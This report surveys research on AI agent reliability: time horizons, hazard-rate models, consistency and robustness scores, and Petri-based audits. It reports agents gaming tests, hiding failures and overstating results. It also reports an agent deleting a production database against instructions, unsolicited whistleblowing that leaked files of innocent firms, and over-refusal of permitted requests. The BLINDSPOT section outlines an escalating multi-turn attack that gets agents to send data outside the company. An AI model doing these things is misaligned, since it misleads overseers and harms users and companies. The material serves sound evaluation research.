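$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The 50% horizon $h$ is then the agent's half-life. This would make sense if long tasks consisted of many subtasks that all had to succeed, as in the $p^T$ argument about compounding errors. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

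Under this model, the horizon at any success rate $p$ is $h \log_2(1/p)$, where $h$ is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours, a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of about 1 minute. At the seven-month doubling time, Ord calculates that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

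The model predicts that the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of about a quarter close enough to a third, given the noise in the data.

Later models depart much further from the constant half-life prediction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts the model's horizon on the original suite at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, a ratio of nearly 11. With a constant half-life, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fits METR's type of curve to the data on Claude Opus 4.6 and finds a slope that implies a ratio of about 10. At that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would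 have an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, compared with 3.9 hours under a constant half-life.

The choice of curve matters even more at higher success rates. With the slope for Claude Opus 4.6, METR's curve puts the 99% horizon at roughly 20 seconds, while the half-life model gives 10 minutes. Neither figure is a measurement, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

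### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

The wide gap between the two horizons is what one would expect if agents were most likely to fail early in a task. The Weibull curve, which engineers use to study when machines break down, can represent this by adding one parameter to the half-life model:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}.$$

When $\kappa = 1$, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is Ord's. The hazard falls as the task goes on when $\kappa$ is less than 1, and rises when it is greater than 1. An agent with a 12-hour horizon and $\kappa = 0.6$ has an 80% horizon of only 1.8 hours, but it completes about 20% of 48-hour tasks, compared with 6% under a constant hazard.

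Zhao recounts that in January 2026 Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves and reported $\kappa$ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. In February, Ord abandoned the constant-hazard hypothesis and concluded that agents' hazard rates probably decline during a task.

The experiments on compounding errors give some reason to expect an agent that has worked for ten hours without trouble to be more likely to fail in the next hour than one that has just started. If the risk fell over time instead, a person supervising the agent could watch the beginning closely and then leave.

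Zhao argues that a time-horizon curve can't settle the question, however precisely researchers measure it. Each point on the curve comes from different tasks, so the curve shows that agents succeed less often on eight-hour tasks than on four-hour tasks, but not what happened in the fifth hour of any run. Either a falling hazard or a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce its shape. Ord had mentioned the possibility of a mixture in a 2025 footnote.

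For example, suppose that an agent has a constant hazard throughout every task, but its half-life is 24 hours on half of the tasks and 1 hour on the other half. It succeeds at 48% of four-hour tasks and 40% of eight-hour tasks. Someone who assumed that all tasks were alike would conclude that the agent has a 52% chance of failing in the first four hours and, if it gets that far, only a 16% chance of failing in the next four. This apparent decline in risk comes entirely from mixing the two kinds of task, as it did for runs with different error rates.

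Zhao proves that the problem is general. If the slope $\beta$ of METR's curve is at most 1, a mixture of tasks that all have constant hazards, or all have rising hazards, can produce exactly the same curve. The fitted slope for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 0.6. The curve can be used to rule out hazards that fall very steeply, but for a slope like this it can't be used to distinguish a moderately falling hazard from a constant or rising one.

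METR's data leaves little doubt that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon on the original suite, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed in every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts at the same task would all have had the same outcome only about 3% of the time.

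"A 50% chance of success" therefore describes GPT-5's average over many tasks better than its chance on any particular task. Running the agent again would have wasted money on a third of these tasks.

### What repeated runs reveal

Repeated runs of the same task give information that the curve doesn't. Zhao's method takes the chance that two runs of a task both succeed (pass^k with $k = 2$) and compares it with the chance that a single run succeeds at a longer task.

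If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a four-hour task as once at an eight-hour task of the same kind, because both require getting through eight hours at the same risk of failure. This holds for easy tasks and hard tasks, so it also holds for any mixture of them. In the example above, the agent succeeds twice at a four-hour task 40% of the time, which is also its success rate on eight-hour tasks.

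If the hazard falls during a task, the two short runs are harder than the single long run, because the agent has to get through the risky beginning twice. If the hazard rises, the long run is harder. Researchers can therefore measure how many times longer a task must be for one success to be as unlikely as two successes at the original length. A factor of 2 indicates a constant hazard, a larger factor indicates a falling hazard, and a smaller factor indicates a rising hazard.

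Zhao applied this to METR's public records, which cover tens of thousands of runs. For GPT-5, the estimated factor was about 1.2 on the original suite and 1.4 on Time Horizon 1.1. No model had a 95% confidence interval entirely above 2, so the repeated runs provide no evidence that hazards fall. The five most capable models tested on the original suite all had intervals entirely below 2, which suggests that hazards rise.

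The newer data is less consistent. Nine of ten leading models had intervals entirely below 2 when Zhao included all the tasks, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent. If a fault in the testing software spoiled several runs at once, their outcomes would match more often than they should, and the hazard would appear to rise. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs that METR had started at different times. The result held for all five leading models on the original suite, but on the newer suite it held for only three of the five models with enough data.

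A more basic difficulty is that the four-hour and eight-hour tasks in METR's suite are different tasks, and the eight-hour ones may be harder for agents from the first minute. That would produce the same pattern even if the risk stayed constant throughout each run. Distinguishing the two explanations would require experiments that vary the length of a single task. The running-total experiment did this, but its task was much simpler than anything a company would give an agent.

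For now, nobody has good evidence that an agent becomes safer to leave alone once it has worked well for a few hours.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, need no contact with other people, and have answers that software can check. METR itself lists these features as unrealistic, along with plentiful resources and few penalties for mistakes, and Witkin discusses the list in *Against the METR graph*. The mild penalties matter especially for safety, because an agent that breaks something and later repairs it can still pass, whereas a company might never recover a deleted database. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that its benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers.

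METR has tested part of this objection. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was novel or the environment changed while the agent worked. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved just as quickly on them as on cleaner ones. METR has since found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons differ in length. This suggests that the growth is real, but that a horizon measured in one kind of work doesn't apply to another. However, even the messiest tasks in the original study were scored automatically, so the study didn't measure how well agents do work that only a person can judge.

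Agents look better when they are scored only by automatic tests. Their performance dropped substantially when METR's researchers judged their work as a whole. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research, reports that maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests on the programming benchmark SWE-bench, either for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

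OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks at the company without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

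Naam used such figures to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. According to Naam, extrapolating METR's chart would have given horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's.

Much of that gap may come from measuring human time differently. METR counts the hours a newcomer would need, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. The benchmark estimate is also extrapolated from models' general test scores, because METR's suite can't measure the newest models reliably.

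The OpenAI figures are hard to reconcile with a single half-life. An agent with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes and a constant chance of failing per minute would complete only about 8% of three-hour tasks, far below the 46% that OpenAI reports for tasks of two to four hours. The large differences between kinds of work could explain this. A few kinds that agents do badly could pull the 80% horizon down to minutes, while others that they do well keep the success rate high on tasks of several hours.

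### Successes obtained by cheating

An automatic check can also pass work that an agent faked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. At least 16% of the successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, according to URIBurner's summary of the report. Some agents searched for hidden test cases, and others wrote exploits that modified themselves. On tasks where progress was hard to measure, agents sometimes did an easier version of the task and overstated what they had achieved.

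MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the expected answers into their programs or tamper with the tests. Some mention in their reasoning an instruction not to cheat and then ignore it.

Cheating at this rate could inflate a time horizon considerably. Suppose an agent passes 50% of eight-hour tasks, but cheats in 16% of those passes. Its success rate without the cheating passes is 42%. If the corrected curve has the slope that Zhao found for Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon falls from 8 hours to about 4.7. The effect is large because the curve is flat, so a small change in success rate corresponds to a large change in task length.

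Before calculating a horizon, METR tries to remove runs in which the agent cheated. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and correct the scores. Any cheating that METR misses still counts as success. Reviewing will get harder as runs get longer and the agents' methods become more elaborate.

### Paid projects as a check

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. It counts how often an agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects, even though GPT-5 already had a time horizon of more than two hours on METR's original suite.

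In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The increase from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months suggests that agents have improved at more than METR's tidy programming tasks. But Claude Fable 5.2's work still fell below a professional's standard on nearly three in five projects.

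## Reliability and robustness measured apart from capability (2026)

Suppose two agents each complete 60% of a company's tasks. One always completes the same three tasks out of five and fails the other two. The other has a 60% chance of completing each task. Both have the same benchmark score, but the company can give the first agent the three tasks it completes and send the other two to a person. It can't divide the work this way with the second agent, which might fail any of them.

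Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, try to measure such differences. The researchers, who work at Princeton University, looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess their systems. They took from them four properties that a success rate doesn't capture:

- Consistency: whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
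- Robustness: how well its performance holds up when conditions change.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it will succeed.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules while doing legitimate work, and how much harm that does.

The study's motivating examples are agents that did harm during ordinary use, such as Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The study does not cover deliberate attacks.

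### Scoring consistency and robustness

To score outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and calculate $\hat p_t$, the share of runs on task $t$ that succeed. The score for that task is

$$c_t = (2\hat p_t - 1)^2,$$

and the agent's outcome consistency is the average of $c_t$ over all the tasks.

The term in brackets is 1 if every run succeeds, 0 if half succeed and −1 if every run fails. Its square is 1 whether every run succeeds or every run fails, so both cases count as perfectly consistent. The first agent in the example above has $\hat p_t = 1$ on three tasks and $\hat p_t = 0$ on two, so it scores 1. If the second agent succeeds in three of five runs on every task, it scores $(2 \times 0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.04$.

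An agent that fails every run of every task also gets a consistency score of 1. The score is meant to add information that accuracy lacks, and accuracy already penalizes failure. A failure that happens every time is also easier to plan around than an occasional one.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, so a score of 0.83 means that two runs of the same task had the same outcome about 89% of the time, and a score of 0.55 means about 72%. Small samples tend to look more lopsided than the true odds, which inflates the score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average about 0.2 rather than 0. The formula in the study's first preprint made scores too low, because it gave 0 to any task with mixed results, even four successes in five, which now scores 0.36.

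Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under the original ones:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right).$$

An agent that completes 80% of tasks as originally worded and 60% after the instructions are reworded has a robustness score of 60/80, or 0.75. A much weaker agent that drops from 20% to 19% scores 0.95. Scores are capped at 1, so the first agent would have scored 1 if rewording had raised its accuracy to 84%. Because random variation can lower a score but can't raise it above 1, an agent unaffected by rewording would still average slightly less than 1.

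The study injected faults such as failed tool calls with a probability of 20%, altered the names and formats that tools use, and had GPT-4o reword each instruction five ways. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency also covers whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money.

### What the 15 agents scored

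The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA's research questions and τ-bench's airline tasks. It used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the worst agent to 80.0% for the best, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because even very weak agents get fairly high reliability scores. The agent with 16.7% accuracy has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, largely because it fails so consistently. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable, so reliability rises with accuracy, though over a narrower range.

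Tool faults reduced accuracy only slightly. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but only two did so when the instructions were reworded. Average robustness was 0.97 for tool faults, 0.95 for changed formats and 0.86 for rewording. Agents may handle tool faults better because a failed call usually returns an error that prompts them to try again, whereas an agent that misreads an instruction gets no such signal.

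Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest this is because larger models know more ways to solve a problem. The tracker's scores follow this pattern for the order of actions but not for outcomes. The most accurate agent scores 0.63 for taking actions in the same order, compared with about 0.75 for two agents whose accuracy is 28% and 44%. The four most accurate agents have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. They reach the same result more often, but the steps they take vary, which makes it harder for a company to approve a procedure in advance.

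### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score is

$$S = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}],$$

where a language model judges whether the agent broke a rule and rates the severity as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. One agent in the tracker broke a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, and still scored 0.97. Including safety in the average would have raised that agent's overall reliability from 0.86 to 0.89.

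Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average hides rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have an excellent average score. They treat safety as a requirement that good scores elsewhere can't offset.

Rare disasters are also hard to measure with a benchmark of this size. Running 26 airline tasks five times each gives 130 runs, and even if none contained a severe violation, the true rate could still be above 2%. For comparison, US aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The newest models broke fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

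### Mild changes and ageing models

The changes may have been too mild. Renaming a field or rewording a request leaves the task the same, and the scores for tool faults may be high only because the test was easy. The researchers acknowledge that they tested a small part of what agents meet in practice, with one scaffold per benchmark. Where possible, they also set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero, and they note that this may make agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

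The results also go out of date quickly. In late November 2026, the newest models in Princeton's tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker had no results for the GPT-6 models or Claude Fable 5.2, so it doesn't show whether they follow the same pattern.

The team also found that its GAIA setup had given agents access to the correct answers, some in a file they could open and others on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The current scores come from a corrected setup.

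### Training on perturbed examples

Lv and colleagues study shifts in requests, tools, tool outputs and domain, including changes that alter what the agent has to do. In this setting, which they call OpenAgent, they trained two copies of a small model on 6,050 examples, mostly of looking up places and doing simple calculations. One copy learned from demonstrations and the other by reinforcement learning.

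The copy trained by reinforcement learning and the copy trained on demonstrations both became less accurate when requests were vague or full of irrelevant detail. Both could read a tool's output in an unfamiliar format, but struggled when a tool returned nothing. The reinforcement learning copy adapted better to changed rules. For example, when a tool's multiplier changed from 0.5 to 0.1, the demonstration copy was more likely to use the old number. When an output named a replacement tool, the demonstration copy often continued as if the original call had worked. It also did much worse after the move from address searches to hospital registration.

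More training could make these problems worse. As the models got better at the familiar tasks, they explored less when a tool failed.

Adding only recoveries or only refusals to the demonstrations had mostly fixed just one problem. Lv and colleagues also combined both with examples that used reworded tool names and descriptions, with three perturbed examples for every seven ordinary ones. The table compares models after 800 training steps with the original model. The first three rows show the percentage-point change in accuracy relative to unchanged conditions.

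| Change at test time | Original model | Ordinary demonstrations | With perturbed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar tool's description now forbids using it | −29.8 | −50.4 | −4.1 |
| A tool's output redirects the agent to another tool | −8.5 | −45.3 | −5.3 |
| Two tools have to run in the opposite order | −8.5 | −28.0 | −9.8 |
| Impossible tasks declined | 12.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

The original model's losses may be smaller partly because its accuracy was lower to begin with. Even so, the model clearly didn't learn to cope with change from ordinary demonstrations.

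The redirection and refusal tests closely resemble the perturbed examples, so it isn't surprising that practice helped. The reversed order is a better test of generalization because none of the perturbations changed the order of tools. Rewording tool names and descriptions alone reduced the loss from reversing the order to 10.6 points. As with domain randomization for robots, someone still has to choose what to vary, but here the benefit extended somewhat beyond those choices. Lv and colleagues tried the method only on demonstrations, with one small model in an artificial environment.

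### A puzzle that changes during play

In real use, several conditions can change at once, partway through a task. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, built a grid puzzle with such changes. The agent must collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the 25 cells around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. Moves can fail, hazards spread and some tiles follow hidden rules. The environment changes every 25 steps, the game moves the agent to another location every 50 steps, and at step 100 the agent's actions become less reliable or more costly.

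Each model played 50 games on each size of board:

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Success generally fell on larger boards, where games last longer. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasize that the ranking changes with board size and suggest that different strategies suit different conditions. But with 50 games per result, the margin of error is about ±13 percentage points, so chance could explain most of the changes in rank. The main experiment also has no games without disturbances, so it can't separate the effect of the disturbances from the difficulty of the puzzle. The Princeton robustness score avoids this problem by dividing by a baseline.

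Some disturbances seemed to help. With the others switched off, GPT-5.2 won almost every game when the game moved it every 10 steps, perhaps because this gave it free exploration. The evidence is weak, since each setting had only five games. If the effect is real, a score capped at 1 would not show it.

### Longer tasks and longer conversations

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) studied how results change with task length. Ten open-weight models each attempted 396 tasks three times. The tasks would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. Average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and was 52.1% on the longest.

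The decline depended heavily on the type of work. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, software engineering scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. METR bases its time horizons on human working time, which can therefore be a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to make a mistake.

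Results on short tasks were also a poor guide to results on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B both completed about 75% of the shortest tasks, but Llama completed 54.5% of the longest and Qwen3 34.3%. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but fourth on the longest, at 66.7%.

These figures are average success rates, so they measure ability on long tasks as much as consistency. Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent, but their numbers don't support this for most models. If a long task is equivalent to four short ones, as they assume, eight of the ten models did better on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours than independent errors would predict. The step and token limits may also have cut off some long runs, which would exaggerate the decline.

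Their "meltdown" measure is also doubtful. It is meant to detect when an agent's behaviour becomes incoherent, yet it flagged 19% of the longest runs by DeepSeek V3, one of the best models. It measures the variety of tools used over five calls, and an agent must use at least four different tools to reach the threshold. A capable agent doing complicated work could easily do that, while an agent stuck repeating one call would not be flagged.

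Over a long conversation, someone can try to make an agent misbehave through a series of requests that may each look reasonable alone. In *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays a user who adapts to the agent's replies. For example, the user might ask for a summary of a sales report, then for individual customers' records, then claim that a manager has approved the request, and finally ask the agent to send the data outside the company.

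All 13 models committed more unsafe acts when conversations could run longer. GPT-4o did so in 5% of cases when limited to one turn and in 22% of full conversations. Of 16 unsafe runs examined more closely, none failed in the first four turns, half had failed by turn 11, and the last failed at turn 19. The numbers are small and the findings are preliminary, but they show how a short test can miss a failure.

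A longer conversation gives the attacker more attempts, so the total share of failures can only go up. The increase doesn't show that agents become careless over time. The attacker also learns from the agent's replies. When the simulated user couldn't see them, GPT-4o's failure rate was half as high, at 11%.

An agent can also keep its rate of unsafe acts low by refusing requests it should carry out. Claude Opus 4.6 acted unsafely in 4% of attacks but completed only 74% of similar requests that the rules allowed. Llama 3.3 70B acted unsafely in 7% of attacks and completed 98% of the allowed requests.

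### Do errors become more random?

If an agent fails on a long task, it may be pursuing the wrong aim or simply behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried to separate these by repeating the same task at least 30 times. They split a model's error into a consistent part and a random part:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

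Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. For a single test that a model passes with probability $p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, and the total error is $1-p$, so error-incoherence equals $p$. A model that always fails scores 0, and one that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9, so a model that rarely fails can have a high score.

The random share of errors rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Hard questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more random, although accuracy was about the same. Errors from larger Qwen3 models were less random on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

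Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They still consider badly chosen training goals a serious problem.

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the random share of a model's errors is a poor guide to danger, since a model with almost no errors can still have a high random share. He also argues that most of the experiments don't show larger models becoming more incoherent. The authors' side agreed in a reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

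The result about length may also have another explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

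Longer reasoning appears to be linked to more varied errors, but this is weak evidence about which dangers to expect, because an agent that deliberately sabotaged one run in a hundred would also count as almost entirely random on this measure.

### Does more capability bring reliability?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would also be reliable, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect. By the consistency formula, an agent with average accuracy $a$ must have an outcome consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$. This minimum is 0.96 at 99% accuracy, but only 0.36 at 80%, the highest accuracy in Princeton's tracker.

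Accuracy guarantees even less about the other properties. The four most accurate agents kept 84% to 90% of their accuracy when the instructions were reworded, while an agent that was only 50% accurate kept 96%. The most accurate agent was also among the worst at recognizing its own failures. Given one task it had completed and one it had failed, it was more confident about the completed one 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

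Newer models also break fewer rules, and their average confidence is closer to their actual success rate. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained for both, though they can't confirm it because the training methods are secret. If so, part of the gain in reliability came from that training rather than from greater capability.

More capable agents are therefore likely to be more reliable on average, but a company can't infer from a high benchmark score that an agent is reliable enough to work alone. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can still be useful if a programmer checks its work, but the same failure rate could be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds overnight.

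## Auditing agents in many simulated scenarios at once (2025–2026)

The Princeton study reran fixed tasks, so it could only reveal problems that arose in those tasks. Developers also want to find harmful behaviour that no existing task brings out, such as an agent switching off the software that monitors it. Testing for one such behaviour by hand is slow, because a researcher has to program the tools, write the fake emails and files, run the models and read the transcripts. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), an open-source program that uses language models to do most of this work.

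### One seed, two branches

An audit involves three models. The target is the model under test, the auditor plays the people and tools that the target deals with, and the judge scores the result. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the process:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a few sentences describing a situation, the tools the target should have and the behaviour to look for.
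2. The auditor turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the target's standing instructions, invents its tools and sends messages as the user.
3. The target replies or calls a tool. No real software runs. The auditor makes up the tool's output, as the emulator in ToolEmu did.
4. If a line of approach leads nowhere, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another.
5. The judge picks out the important passages of the transcript, then scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

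Each seed gets its own auditor, so hundreds of audits can run at once.

For example, a researcher might want to know whether an office agent admits that it lacks data. The seed describes a manager who needs the sales total for January to March, and a folder with a damaged March file. In the first branch, the agent opens the files, gets an error for March, and reports a two-month total with a note that March is missing. The auditor then rolls back to the manager's request and rewrites it so that the manager needs the number for a slide in five minutes and wants no commentary. In the second branch, the agent gets the same error but reports a three-month total without mentioning that it guessed the March figure.

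The judge would probably give the second branch a higher deception score. A human reader might object that the manager invited the omission by demanding no commentary, which is one reason researchers still have to read the transcripts.

The target has no access to the first branch, because the deleted messages are no longer in its context. The sales folder exists only in text that the auditor wrote, so rolling back the conversation also restores the whole environment. Go-Explore needed a simulator's saved state or a replay of earlier actions to do the same.

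Rollback also lets the auditor edit what the target has written. In one experiment, the auditor gave reasoning models true-or-false logic questions, changed their written reasoning to support the opposite answer, and had them answer again from the altered version. The models ignored the altered reasoning more often on easier questions, so their answers to those depended less on what they had written. Anthropic's researchers had needed more than an afternoon to build this experiment from scratch, but recreating it in Petri took about 15 minutes.

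Auditors need a lot of guidance. Early versions asked leading questions and kept pushing after a refusal instead of rolling back. Anthropic improved this by rewriting the auditor's instructions, but found that models were still poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. The range of an audit therefore depends on what people think to put in the seeds.

### The pilot

Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seeds. Five models served as both auditor and judge: OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each auditor ran every seed once per target, which gave $111 \times 5 = 555$ transcripts for each target. All five judges scored every transcript, for a total of 2,775 scores per target.

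Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 had the highest scores for deceiving users, mostly because of extreme scenarios. Anthropic reported averages from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a broad scale of misaligned behaviour from 0 to 1. Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS 120B often formatted their tool calls incorrectly, which makes their results hard to interpret, since a model that can't operate its tools has fewer chances to misuse them.

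The 2,775 scores are much weaker evidence than 2,775 separate tests would be, because five judges read each transcript. The judges were also inconsistent, with a typical correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 between two sets of scores from the same judge on the same transcripts. GPT-5 scored OpenAI's models more favorably than the other judges did. One of the auditors, Gemini 2.5 Pro, confused its role with the target's in about 10% of transcripts. Averaging over five auditors and five judges reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but can't remove errors that all five share.

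### Reporting companies for harmless acts

In some scenarios, models discovered wrongdoing at the fictional company they worked for and tried to report it to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic followed up with a controlled study. The targets worked as autonomous agents on routine tasks, such as summarizing documents for a meeting, and the evidence of wrongdoing was deep in the files. The researchers changed one feature of the scenario at a time.

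Autonomy had a large effect on whistleblowing. Agents that expected to report to a human user usually told that user and did nothing else. Agents were also less likely to contact outsiders if the company's leaders weren't involved. With all the features in place, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 out of 1 for whistleblowing and GPT-5 scored about 0.25. Without autonomy, GPT-5's score fell below 0.05. Dramatic lines such as "The FDA cannot find out about this" made a measurable difference only for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1.

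Models sometimes tried to report companies that had done nothing wrong, though less often than they tried to report guilty ones. One of these innocent companies was putting sugar in candy. Another was dumping clean water into the ocean, which was safe according to the files.

According to Anthropic, the models were partly playing a role in what they took for a story, where hidden documents usually mean that somebody ought to expose the company. Kutasov and colleagues gave a similar explanation for blackmail. But the files about clean water also contained messages about keeping the dumping "under wraps", and a person reading them might have doubted the company's assurances too. Either way, a real agent that did this would have made a false accusation and leaked private documents.

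### Scores that compare models

Scores for misaligned behaviour depend on the choice of seeds, so a score of 0.15 doesn't mean that a model misbehaves in 15% of its work. Researchers chose the seeds to provoke particular behaviours, and each behaviour's average also includes many seeds not meant to provoke it. If Anthropic had added 111 seeds about correcting spelling, every model's deception score would have fallen by roughly half without any change in the models' honesty.

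Rollback makes the numbers even less like measures of how often a behaviour occurs. If a model has a 2% chance of misbehaving in each branch and the auditor tries ten branches, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. The judge's scores also reflect how serious a behaviour is, so a few severe cases can produce the same average as many mild ones.

Comparisons between models are more meaningful because every target faces the same seeds, auditors and judges, but they are still rough. The auditors adapt to what each target does, so no two targets have the same conversation, and a different choice of seeds could change the ranking.

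### What 555 runs can rule out

As with pass@k, the chance of seeing a behaviour at least once in $n$ independent runs is $1-(1-q)^n$, where $q$ is its probability in each run. If a behaviour occurs in 1 run in 1,000, an audit the size of the pilot (555 runs) would have about a 43% chance of seeing it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 runs.

If none of the runs shows the behaviour, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

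$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 555 runs, this is about 0.5%. At that rate, an agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day would misbehave in about 500 of them.

Both calculations assume independent runs, but the pilot ran each seed five times, once per auditor. If the scenario alone determines whether a model misbehaves, the four extra runs add no information. In that case, if 1 scenario in 1,000 would trigger the behaviour, 111 randomly chosen scenarios have only about an 11% chance of including one, and a clean result rules out only rates above 2.7%. A real audit probably falls between this extreme and full independence.

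The seeds are also far more provocative than a random sample of real use would be, so a model may misbehave much less often in practice than in an audit. If the seeds miss a whole class of situations, extra runs won't reveal what the model does there. Very long runs are one such gap, since Petri transcripts often contain tens of thousands of tokens, while OpenAI's 25-hour Codex run used about 13 million.

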